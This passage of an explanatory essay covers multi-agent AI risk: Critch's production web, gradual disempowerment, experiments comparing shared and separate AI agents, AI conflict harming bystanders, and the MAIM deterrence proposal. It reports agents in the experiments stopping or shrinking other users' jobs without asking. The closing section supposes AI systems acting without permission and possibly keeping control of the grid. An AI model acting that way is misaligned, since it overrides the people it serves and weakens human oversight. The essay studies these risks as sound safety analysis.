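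People own shares in these companies and many become rich, but they gradually lose the ability to tell whether the companies' activities are good for them. The companies have become too complicated to understand and too important to switch off. The companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually breathable air, until people can no longer survive.

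Critch thinks competition could cause harm that can't be blamed on any one AI system. If one company's AI refused to poison a river, the company would lose business to another whose AI would do it. He calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it leads to much the same outcome whichever agents take part. Rival systems can't contain the process, since competition between them drives it.

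*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, extends the argument from companies to all of society. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films need audiences. If AI can fill all these roles, those institutions will have less reason to look after people. Governments funded by oil revenue, for example, can often ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

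Losses in one area would then make losses in the others harder to resist. As people earned a smaller share of income, they would have less money to influence politics. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would be reluctant to regulate them, and AI-made news and entertainment could persuade people that this was acceptable. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in the permanent loss of human influence, and perhaps in extinction, without any AI seizing power.

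*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes why competitors would keep increasing their reliance on AI. People who won't rely on it fall behind those who do, and AI then sets a pace that only more AI can match. Eventually, people would lose their livelihoods if they switched the machines off.

### Whether a personal assistant for everyone would help

In the discussion of Critch's post, Paul Christiano objected that AI systems that are really trying to help people should notice that the air is becoming unbreathable and say so. They could explain what the automated companies were doing, advise shareholders how to vote and help negotiate a treaty. On this view, Critch's story works only if the individual systems are misaligned after all, because otherwise people would get better advice.

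The objection is strongest against the idea that people would drift into suffocation without realising it, since excellent advisers would probably warn them. But knowing about a shared problem often isn't enough to solve it. Everyone in a fishing village may know that the fish are running out, and each family may still do better by fishing while it can. An assistant loyal to one family might only help that family catch more fish.

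In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a small version of this problem. They gave a group of users either one shared AI agent or a separate agent each, and made the users share something scarce. In one setting, four to 16 researchers needed more computing than their overnight budget allowed. In another, patients with urgent problems needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the other two, programmers had to get repairs into a shared project before a deadline, and groups of friends ordered food or booked a place to stay.

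Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings, even when they could talk to one another. With the model Claude Opus 5, the results in three of them were:

| Setting and measure | One agent for everybody | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of work done, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
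| Shared project: value of repairs included, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |

When friends ordered food or booked a trip, a single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

As groups grew from four agents to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything at all fell from 82% to 25%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this, though runs with such interference usually produced more value. More communication didn't reliably improve results. At the clinic, with four of the five models, agents that couldn't message one another did at least as well as those that could. In 80% of the cases where a team of Opus 5 agents failed a patient whose details had arrived in pieces, at least one agent had learned all the relevant facts.

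These agents were mostly trying to help their own users, so the results support Critch's claim that loyal systems can do badly as a group. Using one agent for everybody would be an unattractive remedy for a whole country because it would concentrate power, but Paliskara and colleagues found other remedies. When they told every clinic agent not to brush off urgent patients, to act on information from any caller and to make the booking before ending the call, success rose from 71% to 95%. That was better than a single agent without those rules. Programmers' agents also did much better once they knew which repairs mattered most, even without a leader.

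So separate assistants can serve a group well under good rules, but the rules in these experiments were written by researchers who could see the whole problem and had nothing to gain from a bad solution. Christiano hopes that assistants would help people agree on their own rules, which the experiments didn't test. To guard against the production web, people would also have to make those rules while they still had enough money and votes to enforce them.

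### People caught in the fight

People could also lose much faster if AI systems fight a war, which may kill people who are neither side's target. Both sides will need electricity, chips and communications, and people depend on much of the same equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an attacker could make household thermostats switch on and off together, creating surges that burn out large transformers, some of which take years to replace. A system that did this to cut power to an enemy's data centre would also cut power to nearby hospitals.

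Even defenders can harm the people they are protecting. In June 1938, the Chinese government broke the dikes of the Yellow River to slow the advancing Japanese army. The flood did slow the army, but it also covered thousands of villages and, by some estimates, killed several hundred thousand Chinese civilians.

The rule for when a rival steps in needs another term to cover this. Let K be the harm to people from the fighting itself, with the other letters as before. The rival fights when:

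a × (H − K) + S > C

Suppose the dangerous system will do 100 units of harm to people (H) and cause its rival a loss of 12 (S) unless the rival fights it. The rival would lose 8 by fighting (C), and the war would do 150 units of harm to people (K). An indifferent rival fights, because 12 is more than 8. A rival that gives harm to people a weight of 0.05 also fights, because the extra 50 units of harm reduce its net gain of 4 by only 2.5. It holds back only if its weight is above 0.08. A system can care about people enough to defend them but too little to avoid a war that kills more of them than it saves.

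Proponents of containment can answer that the threat of such a war should stop it from starting, and that most of the fighting might be between programs on computers, where deleting a rival's copies needn't hurt anyone. A short fight that one side clearly wins may indeed hurt no one. But a losing side has more reason to attack power stations, and if it doesn't value human life, the harm to hospital patients won't deter it.

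### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on governments, rather than AI systems, for deterrence. Any state that tries to dominate the world with AI threatens the others whether or not it keeps control of its system, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch its nuclear missiles because both would be destroyed.

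States could start by spying on a rival's AI developers. If that wasn't enough, they could secretly corrupt its training data, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or nearby power plants. Later they could bomb the data centres, then threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are hard to hide and harder to defend. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one. They want governments to agree on what each kind of attack would mean, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots for customers.

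MAIM also relies on rivalry, but between governments, so it avoids several problems with relying on AI systems to check each other. Governments would act before a dangerous system existed, so they wouldn't have to defeat it. Because their citizens and leaders are human, governments that protected themselves from a rogue AI would also protect at least some people. They also don't share training data with the system they are trying to stop. But MAIM is meant for large projects that threaten the balance of power. It would do little about a system already running in thousands of places, or about the slow displacement that Critch and Kulveit describe.

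Critics doubt that mutual sabotage would work like nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states can't see clearly how far a rival has got, or be confident that sabotage would stop it. Sabotage also has to come before the rival succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. If a state had a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and a 70% chance of then disabling it, the project would get through about half the time. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), was more sympathetic but wanted an earlier trigger, because it may be too late to act once AI has taken over its own research, which is when Hendrycks and colleagues expect the greatest danger.

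Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for poor visibility. AI inspectors could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing secrets. That would bring back the problem of trusting one AI system to judge another, although each government could send its own inspector.

Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. If deterrence fails and states race to build superintelligence, officials might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of it because losing to an enemy seems worse. If three powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 27%.

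### How wars put AI systems in charge

Sabotage could start a war, and wars tend to make people less careful about what they deploy. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines this for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly. There were 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

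They see three ways such a conflict could increase the danger of losing control. An army short of time and soldiers may use an AI system before anyone has tested it properly. A government whose officials have fled or died may let AI systems take over intelligence, coordination and decisions, which gives a misaligned system far more power than it would have in peacetime. And with many human and AI participants on a battlefield, people may struggle to notice that a system has gone wrong, identify it, or stop it.

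Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and don't try to quantify it. Each danger has a counterargument. Soldiers want weapons that behave predictably, AI might assist officials without replacing them, and better monitoring could make failures easier to spot. All three dangers also depend on smaller states and armed groups getting very capable systems. That looks easier now that anyone can download a model about three months behind the best public ones.

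The same pressures would apply in a war against a dangerous AI system. If the fifth system attacked the grid, the other four companies might have only minutes to respond, and their staff would be too slow to approve each move. The companies would have good reason to let their systems act without permission, share control of the switches and ignore the usual limits. Even if those systems won and saved the hospital, people would then have to persuade them to hand back the grid, or find engineers who still knew how to run it.
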